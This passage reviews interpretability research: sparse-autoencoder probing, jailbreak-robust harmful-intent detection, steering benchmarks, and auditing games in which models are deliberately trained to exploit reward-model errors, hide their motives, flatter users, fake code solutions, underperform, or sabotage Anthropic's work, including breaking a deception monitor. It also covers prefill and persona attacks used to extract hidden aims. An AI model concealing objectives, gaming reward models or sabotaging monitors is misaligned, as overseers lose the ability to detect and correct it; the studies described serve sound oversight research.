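Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study to avoid that mistake. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification problems, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a place is in Manhattan, or a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

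The researchers had good reason to think SAEs would help. An ordinary probe has to set a weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an activation vector. With only twenty examples, many different sets of weights will fit, and most of those will fail on new text. If an SAE already has a feature for basketball, a probe can use that feature and ignore nearly everything else. So for each problem they found the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on those alone. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

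The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then uses it on separate test data. They measured how well this practitioner did with and without SAE probes among the methods. They scored performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

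With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 problems, and the average score fell slightly. Nobody had expected SAEs to shine there, so the researchers made the problems harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: they cut the training set from 1,024 examples to as few as two.
- Class imbalance: they varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- Label noise: they gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
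- Distribution shift: on eight problems they tested the probes on a different kind of text, for example by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance when data were scarce or classes were imbalanced, although the practitioner sometimes chose them for as many as 40 problems. The quiver test is not meaningful when the validation data are wrong or unrepresentative, so for noisy labels and distribution shift the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions.

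One SAE feature failed under distribution shift. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, because it represented the two English words rather than the concept of a living room.

The study ran all its main tests on the layer of the model where ordinary methods did best. This may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage, because an ordinary probe can detect a concept by combining many weak signals, even at a layer where no single feature represents the concept well. The study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

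Even a good score for an SAE probe would not necessarily show that the SAE had learned meaningful features, because the partly random SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when probes could use five features at once.

### Advantages that disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues did find several apparent wins for SAEs along the way, and most of them vanished when they improved the baseline.

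Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting requests for help with biological misuse. Their SAE probes used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues looked only at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the maximum over the whole prompt, the share of the datasets they tried on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

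Anthropic had treated the ordinary probe in the same way, by taking the highest value that each number in the activation vector reached across the text. This handicaps the ordinary probe, because a single number in the raw activations rarely stands for one concept, so its maximum means little. When Kantamneni and colleagues used a more suitable baseline, a probe that learns how much weight to give each word, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

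Something similar happened when the researchers used SAEs to find errors in data. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and it conflicted with many of the labels in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. When the researchers read those sentences, the feature was usually right. The combined vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, of human and ChatGPT text, a feature for full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about how AI writes.

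People hope to make discoveries like these with SAEs, but logistic regression picked out the same sort of mislabelled sentences. When the researchers ran their ordinary probe for AI text over 2.8 million words and word fragments from other sources, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which showed just as well that the probe was relying on punctuation. The SAE's one remaining advantage was that, on the sentences CoLA had mislabelled, its single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels, presumably because the probe had learned some of the faults.

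The researchers concluded that baselines deserve as much effort as the method being tested. They got a negative result only because they kept working on the baseline after their own method had outperformed it.

### Harmful requests in disguise

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, also took part in a parallel study at Google DeepMind, so the two results are not fully independent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published that study in March 2025. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage, so they chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot.

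Jailbreaks made the task difficult. These are wordings meant to trick a model into complying with a request it would normally refuse. The team trained its probes on harmful and harmless requests, with four jailbreaks applied to some of them, and tested the probes on requests from other collections with two jailbreaks absent from training. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful. Some training prompts asked only how many words a dangerous request contained, and some test prompts asked the model to repeat such a request in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 examples and this test set had 3,850.

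The team expected an ordinary linear probe to do well on familiar prompts but poorly on unfamiliar ones, because it had so many ways to fit accidental details. They expected a probe that used a few SAE features to be more robust. Instead, the ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes that used one SAE feature generally could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

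Smith and colleagues worried that their comparison was unfair because the SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversation. They trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and retrained the old ones, but this closed only about half of the gap. Part of the remaining problem was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts but hardly changed on familiar ones.

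The SAEs helped the ordinary probe in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. Early on, the team noticed that one of the best SAE features for telling harmless requests from harmful ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. Otherwise the probe would presumably have learned them too, and might have done worse on the final test.

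### A decision with several causes

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that their team was giving basic SAE research lower priority. They still intended to use SAEs, especially to investigate puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. More encouragingly for engineers, they also concluded that linear probes were already good enough to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

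Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thought the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a flawless SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce a probe that copes better with unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is an interesting idea but not a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the probe could use.

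The DeepMind team accepted part of this, conceding in its post that it had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. Nanda, however, would have been content if SAEs had come close. He took the large gap to mean that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because "harmful intent" is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

He also told Marks that he had changed his mind so drastically for reasons beyond this one study. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, including other kinds of probing and removing dangerous knowledge from a model. SAEs had many faults, such as missing features and feature absorption, and their few successes seemed to him either contrived or related to discovery. He wrote that "if SAEs are awesome," it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the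 harmful-intent result.

This changed practice as well as opinion. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations better. The work became productive when the team asked what it could do with SAEs. Casper had asked for much the same thing in 2023, but Nanda said that the failures persuaded him.

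Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if it serves only as a classifier and nobody examines the direction it has learned. On that view, the harmful-intent study is bad news for interpretability as a whole, because the task turned out not to require any understanding of the model.

### Steering a model or just asking it

Researchers can also use SAE features to change what a model does, though the obvious alternative is to prompt it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods.

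They worked with two layers in each of two small Gemma models and took 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs, because each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, some that involved the concept and some that did not.

Half of the benchmark tests detection, and the other half tests steering, for example whether a method can get the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering an unrelated question. A language model gives each response separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, 3 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), which penalizes a low mark on any one of them. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single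 zero makes the whole score zero, so a response that mentions the bridge but ignores the question gets nothing. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best of 14 settings on half of the instructions and measured its performance on the other half.

These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
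| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs did much worse than simpler methods at both detection and steering. In detection, they did worse than a classifier that counts words. But the SAE features were chosen by their descriptions, without the training examples that most of the other methods used. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original failure at detection was due to poor descriptions. The features chosen this way were slightly worse at steering.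 Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas, so SAEs might do better with better descriptions.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up with what they call a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features to the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active through much of each post tagged "baseball" and seldom active in other posts. They discarded rare tags, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench* (a score of about 0.6 on the same model), but prompting still did better.

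This is good evidence that *AxBench* underestimated what some SAE features can do. It isn't a matched comparison with LoRA, though, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, while LoRA was tested on the concepts *AxBench* supplied. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. Someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept still can't count on finding a feature for it.

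They also argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That won't matter to an engineer who wants a poem about baseball, but it matters more when prompting is not an option, such as when researchers want a model to stop suspecting that it is being tested. Even then, the method that worked in the case Nanda admires was a simple difference between activations, without an SAE.

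### Concepts nobody specified

The best reply to these failures is that the comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that in every case researchers had chosen a concept in advance, such as "basketball player" or "harmful intent", and the method had to find or produce it. Many methods do this well, and an SAE starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the activations it came from.

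SAEs succeeded on tasks where the researcher was looking for the concept itself. A researcher might have thousands of headlines, know how many clicks each one got, and want to know what attracts readers. A linear probe can predict the clicks but doesn't show which concepts its predictions depend on. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which of them go with more clicks. By "unknown", Peng and colleagues mean only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but not everyone would have guessed that it attracts clicks.

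They add that errors do less harm in this kind of work. A feature for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the idea, which somebody can then test by labeling the headlines properly.

One of the 113 problems in the probing study was to identify whether a name belonged to a basketball player. This is a known concept, so anyone who can list a few players can train a probe for it. Suppose instead that a model gives wrong birth dates for some athletes and not for others, and nobody knows why. There is no concept to train a probe on, but a list of SAE features that are active on the wrong answers could suggest one, perhaps retired players or names shared with somebody more famous. The SAE offers an advantage over a probe only in the second case, though the names and the model may be the same in both.

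But discovery depends on the descriptions of features, which can be wrong. In one dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, the task was to recognise places in Italy. The best feature did this with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone reading the descriptions to find out what the model represents would have been misled.

Marks points to a third kind of case that the distinction leaves out, in which people know the concept but have no data that isolate it. He and his colleagues had stopped a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. They had no examples labelled by gender, so they examined the SAE features and deleted the ones that concerned it. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task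 was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones, but he maintains that almost no other technique could even be tried on them. A commenter doubted that the problem would come up much, because people with the resources for interpretability work could usually collect the data.

### Reading the transcripts instead

Simpler methods can also be used for discovery, and the most obvious is to have a language model read the texts and report what it finds. One of the DeepMind researchers told Marks in 2025 that he did not know whether SAEs produced better hypotheses than such methods, some of which need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training.

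Movva and others had already compared their SAE method on the headlines with prompting a language model, older statistical ways of finding topics, and the same procedure without the SAE. The SAE version produced more hypotheses that held up statistically, and people rated them more helpful.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues, including Nanda, found a similar advantage when they looked for differences between chatbots. They passed the chatbots' replies through a separate Llama model with an SAE attached, and counted how often each feature was active on each chatbot's text. This showed, for instance, that Grok-4 points out ambiguities in a question more often than other leading models. The differences they found were larger on average than those a language model found by comparing replies directly, and using the language model cost two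 to eight times as much.

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten odd texts, some of them in Croatian and full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the hidden patterns. The language model found them in some orderings of the texts but missed them in others.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), again with Nanda as an author, appeared two months later and was less favourable to SAEs. It improved the language-model method, adapted the SAE one and changed the measure. Jiang and colleagues had scored a finding by how much more often one chatbot showed the behaviour than the other, which combines how common the behaviour is with how accurately it distinguishes the chatbots. A behaviour that appears in 5% of cases, always from the same chatbot, gets the same score of five percentage points as one that appears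 in every case but points to the right chatbot only 52.5% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore scored frequency and accuracy separately, on 500 prompts that neither method had seen, and also had language models rate how interesting the findings were.

The two methods came out about equal on all three. The language model's findings were more general. When Google released a preview of a new Gemini model, for example, both methods detected that it used more tables, but the SAE method reported this as more use of "the pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". A higher share of the language model's findings were also confirmed on the texts they came from. Cost was not measured, so SAEs may still be cheaper. On quality, though, a stronger baseline had removed most of the SAEs' advantage in discovery, as had happened with their earlier wins.

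Kempf and colleagues included two models with planted flaws to see what the methods missed. One was a Qwen model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The other was a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method found this assumption, which hardly ever showed in the replies, even to prompts that might have brought it out.

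Kempf and colleagues think that someone with access to Gemma's activations could plausibly have found it. In their experiment and in Jiang and colleagues', the SAE belonged to a separate model that only read the replies. Such experiments can't show whether SAEs are better than simpler methods when researchers apply them to the suspect model itself, as some teams did in Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective.

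## Auditing games as a test of interpretability tools

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. This format addresses several of the critics' charges. The investigators can't choose a task that suits their tools. The organisers know the right answer, so a plausible story about a few features isn't enough. Some teams can also work without interpretability tools, which provides a baseline for comparison. In *Automating Auditing*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested such a game to Redwood Research, then a new organisation. He later helped to run the best-known one, which Anthropic published in March 2025.

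### A model with a known motive

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers. People can't judge every answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the judgements, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them at its users' expense. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a chatbot that does this:

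1. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, reward models score recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. They had a language model write documents that treated the errors as fact, such as paper abstracts, company memos and a food blog, and continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. The model learned about the errors but did not yet exploit them.
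3. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning.
4. They also trained it to hide its motive, using prompts designed to make it confess.

A model that had merely picked up 47 habits would have no reason to exploit the other five errors, but this one began to exploit them too. It also exploited errors it had only just read about. In one case the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give high scores to blocks of computer code, and asked it about a different article, about solar panels. The model put its answer in a code block. It followed such reports more often when they were about reward models than when they were about, say, mathematicians.

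Unlike Casper with his two puzzle networks, Marks and colleagues had good evidence of what their model had learned, so they could grade other people's explanations of it.

### Four teams

The organisers gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. The teams first looked for anything worrying. The organisers then pointed out the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and asked the teams to find its cause and other behaviours with the same cause. This habit was one of the five that nobody had trained directly. To win, a team had to trace it to the model's knowledge of reward-model errors and list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

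Three teams received the model's weights and training data, as a developer's own auditors would. The data included 4.5 million sequences of text, and about one in 10,000 came from the planted documents. The organisers asked one of these teams not to use SAEs. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only prompt the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the planted documents | Hours taken | Total researcher-hours |
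|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Prefilled replies and SAE features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

The researcher on Team 1 took a phrase from the game's instructions and gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." They then read through the SAE features that were most active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors, and the training examples that activated it most were the planted documents.

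Team 2 chatted with the model, listed its oddities and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject. Related features led the team to training examples that still contained hidden reasoning, which the organisers had meant to delete. The team eventually put the oddities into one prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward-model errors.

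Team 3 relied on prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and having the model continue it. The team began the reply with what looked like private notes: "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that the organisers had invented as the source of the 52 errors. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found a planted document by luck. It had searched for Carlos Mendoza, a name in one of the training examples, and the language model that wrote the planted documents often used that name.

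Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It did notice that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.

The teams' times show little about whether SAEs helped, because there were so few teams. The fastest team, which used an SAE, took 90 minutes, but this is the time of the fastest individual in what the organisers had planned as a single team with SAEs. They split that team in two after a member in New York found the documents before most of the Californian members were awake. The rest of the original team also used SAEs, and needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without them.

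### Were the SAEs needed?

Team 3's success shows that the game could be won without SAEs, and Marks and colleagues later found an even simpler way. They used a small open-source model to rank the training documents by similarity in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and a planted document came twentieth. This search did not use the model under investigation, so it could not have revealed that model's hidden knowledge. Team 1's feature may also have only matched one text about badly behaved AI with another.

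The researchers tried other starting points to see whether SAEs could do more. As the model writes a recipe with inappropriate chocolate, some of its active features concern reward-model errors, whereas searching the data for such a recipe only turns up more recipes. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in ordinary conversations. Of the SAE's million features, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of those concerned reward-model errors.

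This is better evidence for SAEs than Team 1's result, because search fails in the same cases. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had trained the SAE on data that included the planted documents. Anthropic's summary of the game (2025) adds that switching the features on and off showed that they caused the behaviour. The full paper, however, reports that strengthening a feature that concerned the errors sometimes made the model less likely to exploit them, and the researchers could not explain why.

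They examined eight techniques in all, this time knowing the answer. Keyword search worked only for someone who already knew roughly what to look for, while searching by meaning often worked if the query described a behaviour. Three techniques used SAE features, and all three could find the relevant ones. The other technique that used the model's internals added random noise to its activations to try to make the model reveal its secret, which it did less than 1% of the time.

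Two black-box techniques, which need only the model's replies, did better than the noise. The first used Team 3's opening, which led 11% of replies to mention reward models or the training method that uses them, although the organisers had trained the model to resist this kind of attack. The second had the model write as someone other than the assistant. When it continued an ordinary text about an assistant with strange behaviours, 57 of 500 attempts revealed important information about the errors. The model may have revealed this much only because the planted documents spelled out the secret.

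Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that they would need more blind experiments to know whether it does in practice. An engineer would still have had no reason to use the SAE.

### Games that agents can replay

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning the same game. With agents, researchers could add or remove one tool, run the agent many times and see how often it won.

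*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argued that success at auditing games could become the field's measure of progress. Neural network designers aim to make models predict better for the same computing power, but alignment researchers have no comparable measure, so newcomers don't know what to work on and a few senior figures decide what counts as promising. Marks proposed that auditing researchers build tools that raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of games. For example, someone who studies the differences between two versions of a model could test whether their method helps an agent notice that training on insecure code has made the model misbehave in other ways.

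He admitted that the field wasn't ready. It had one good model for open-ended audits, and his team had used that model to both improve and test the agent. Building the model had taken 8 to 12 months of staff time, though he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months.

In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo, a fellow researcher, called its title an "oxymoron". He argued that great science produces new concepts, and that nobody can score these on a scale designed for the old ones. If physicists after Galileo had settled on a number to improve, he said, they would have missed most of what followed. Ngo also thought a bad measure was worse than none. Marks agreed with that, but said Ngo had given no reason to think this one was bad. In his view, researchers can best show that an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can.

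Fabien Roger, a co-author of the paper on the 2025 game, thought that the models mattered more than the agents. He expected most methods to succeed nearly always or hardly ever on a given model. He therefore thought it less important to raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% than to find models on which every existing method fails, and then find a method that clearly works on them. Marks agreed that building the models was the hard part, but pointed out that without agents nobody could repeat the test.

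### Reading activations as text

In 2026 Anthropic used the same game to test a new tool that turns activations into readable English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool. Kantamneni had earlier led the study in which SAE probes failed to improve on simple ones.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and has to reproduce the activation. The researchers train the two together and measure how well they do:

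variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The verbaliser writes nonsense at first, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To test whether the text is related to the model's behaviour, the researchers took a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the NLA's text to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

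Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit in which an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that a model was knowingly exploiting reward-model errors. Anthropic trained the NLA and SAE for this audit on general text without the planted documents. This made the test harder for the SAE, because Anthropic's earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents and failed with one that wasn't. When the agent could not see the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read in the NLA's text that this was a known reward-model bias.

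The human team without access to the data had failed, so this is real progress, even though the agent still lost at least 85% of the time. But when the agent could search only the text that contained the planted documents, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. The agent did worse with all the training data, because it tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training and spent its time searching the wrong data. The NLA did help in that case. The SAE did not reliably help under any conditions.

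The researchers had built the NLA from the suspect model, so the NLA started out with whatever that model had learned from the planted documents. When the NLA's text mentions reward-model errors, that information may come from the activation or from this earlier training. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it matters more if someone cites the text as evidence of what the model was doing at that moment.

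NLA outputs also contain made-up details, such as phrases that never appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims which recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. However, they could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning. The method also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every activation becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of text. The choice of layer matters too, because the outputs of NLAs trained on a later layer of the suspect model never mentioned reward models.

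### Fifty-six models

All these results came from a single flawed model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then used a milder and a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which gave four models for each behaviour.

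The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. The researchers added one tool at a time and ran each combination 16 times per model. They counted a run as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
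| Prefilled replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools were all black-box. White-box tools, which use the model's activations, helped most on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs made little difference on any type of model.

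SAEs did help in individual cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The features pointed it towards AI policy, and it then asked the right questions. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs when it used prefilled replies with a helper.

An auditing agent can fail to use the right clue even when a tool provides it. On a model that faked its programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also left the plain-text tool unused in two thirds of the runs where it was available, until the researchers gave that tool a helper. The ranking therefore depends partly on how well each tool suits a small AI model. The SAE tool also took its features from 50 general prompts, whereas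 Team 2 in the 2025 game had looked at features while the model was misbehaving. The chocolate example suggests that SAEs are most useful when applied to misbehavior as it happens.

Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these tools so far, and it favours the simpler ones. If anything, the models' training should have made prefilling less effective, because the researchers used prefilled replies when training them not to confess. On the most difficult models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

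### An audit of saboteurs

Anthropic also wanted to know whether its pre-release audits would catch a model that was working against the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They instructed it to sabotage that work, recorded what it did, and trained three new models on the records with the instruction removed. One of the three also learned from documents that described and justified the sabotage. The researchers did not train these saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Two harmless models served as controls.

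Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI models for deception, and its repair made the detection functions return nothing.

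On its own, Petri clearly identified only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but these warnings got lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The two harmless models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Bowman succeeded because he read the highest-scoring conversations himself.

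The audit succeeded by examining what the models wrote and did, without using SAEs or circuits. The test was also easy in one important respect, because the saboteurs sometimes did obvious damage or stated their aims outright. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

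### Planted flaws and natural ones

Greenblatt and Shlegeris had foreseen a problem with all such tests in their 2023 dialogue with Nanda. Suppose researchers want to know whether a tool would catch a model that had learned to deceive people without anyone intending it. If they limit how the test model's builders can plant the deception, for example to training on examples, it may be much easier to find than deception that arose naturally. If they set no limits, the builders can train the model to defeat the tool, and may succeed even if the tool would have caught natural deception. In either case, nobody knows how much the difficulty of finding planted deception differs from that of finding the natural kind.

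The games of 2025 and 2026 mostly risk being too easy. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their documents stated the model's secret outright, whereas a natural objective might never be written down. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations. Both groups trained their models not to confess, but neither trained them to evade SAEs or other white-box tools. The overly severe test that Greenblatt and Shlegeris described is therefore still missing.

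One response is to plant flaws in many different ways and trust only the tools that work on most of them. This is why *AuditBench* has four versions of each behaviour. Its ranking of tools changed with the training method, which counts against the reply that the games can at least rank tools even if the success rates mean little. If natural flaws are more like those in the hardest of the 56 models than those in the easiest, the benchmark gives little reason to choose any of its tools over plain chat.

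In his comments on Marks's proposal, Greenblatt argued that black-box methods do well in these games partly because current models are bad at keeping secrets. He did not expect such methods to work on the systems that worried him most. If he is right, interpretability may look worse in today's games than it would on those systems, but the games can't test whether it would do any better there.

Marks's answer was to add natural flaws to the tests, because he feared that researchers who used only planted ones would develop tools that worked on nothing else. NLAs have already helped with one natural flaw. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's text showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and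 they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

A case like this can confirm that a tool found something real, but it doesn't show how much the tool missed. To measure that, Marks suggested auditing released models whose faults had since come to light, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. An agent's score would be the share of the known faults that it found. But the test would cover only faults that users or developers had noticed, not aims that a model had successfully concealed.

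## Whether interpretability must prove itself on practical tasks

A tool succeeds in an auditing game if it finds the flaw, even if nobody understands the model better afterwards. Casper wanted to judge the whole field in roughly the same way, by what engineers could do with its results, and his complaints about benchmarks and baselines follow from this. Most sciences would have failed this test in their first decade, and several researchers thought the critics had chosen the wrong test.

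Segerie's version of the demand concerned safety plans more than engineering. People justified interpretability with stories about how it would one day help prevent a disaster. Segerie went through Nanda's list of twenty such stories and rejected most of them. His broadest objection was that whatever people hoped to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He also thought serious risks from AI might be close, and that work on governance and coordination was underfunded by comparison. In the comments on his post, he singled out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve.

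Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because major discoveries open up uses that nobody could have imagined beforehand. People could not have listed the applications of electricity, for instance, before they knew what it was. To Ngo, interpretability looked like the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and he thought that was reason enough to do it. Segerie answered that any research could be defended in the same way. In his view, people can only choose between research programmes by looking at the difficulties of each. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

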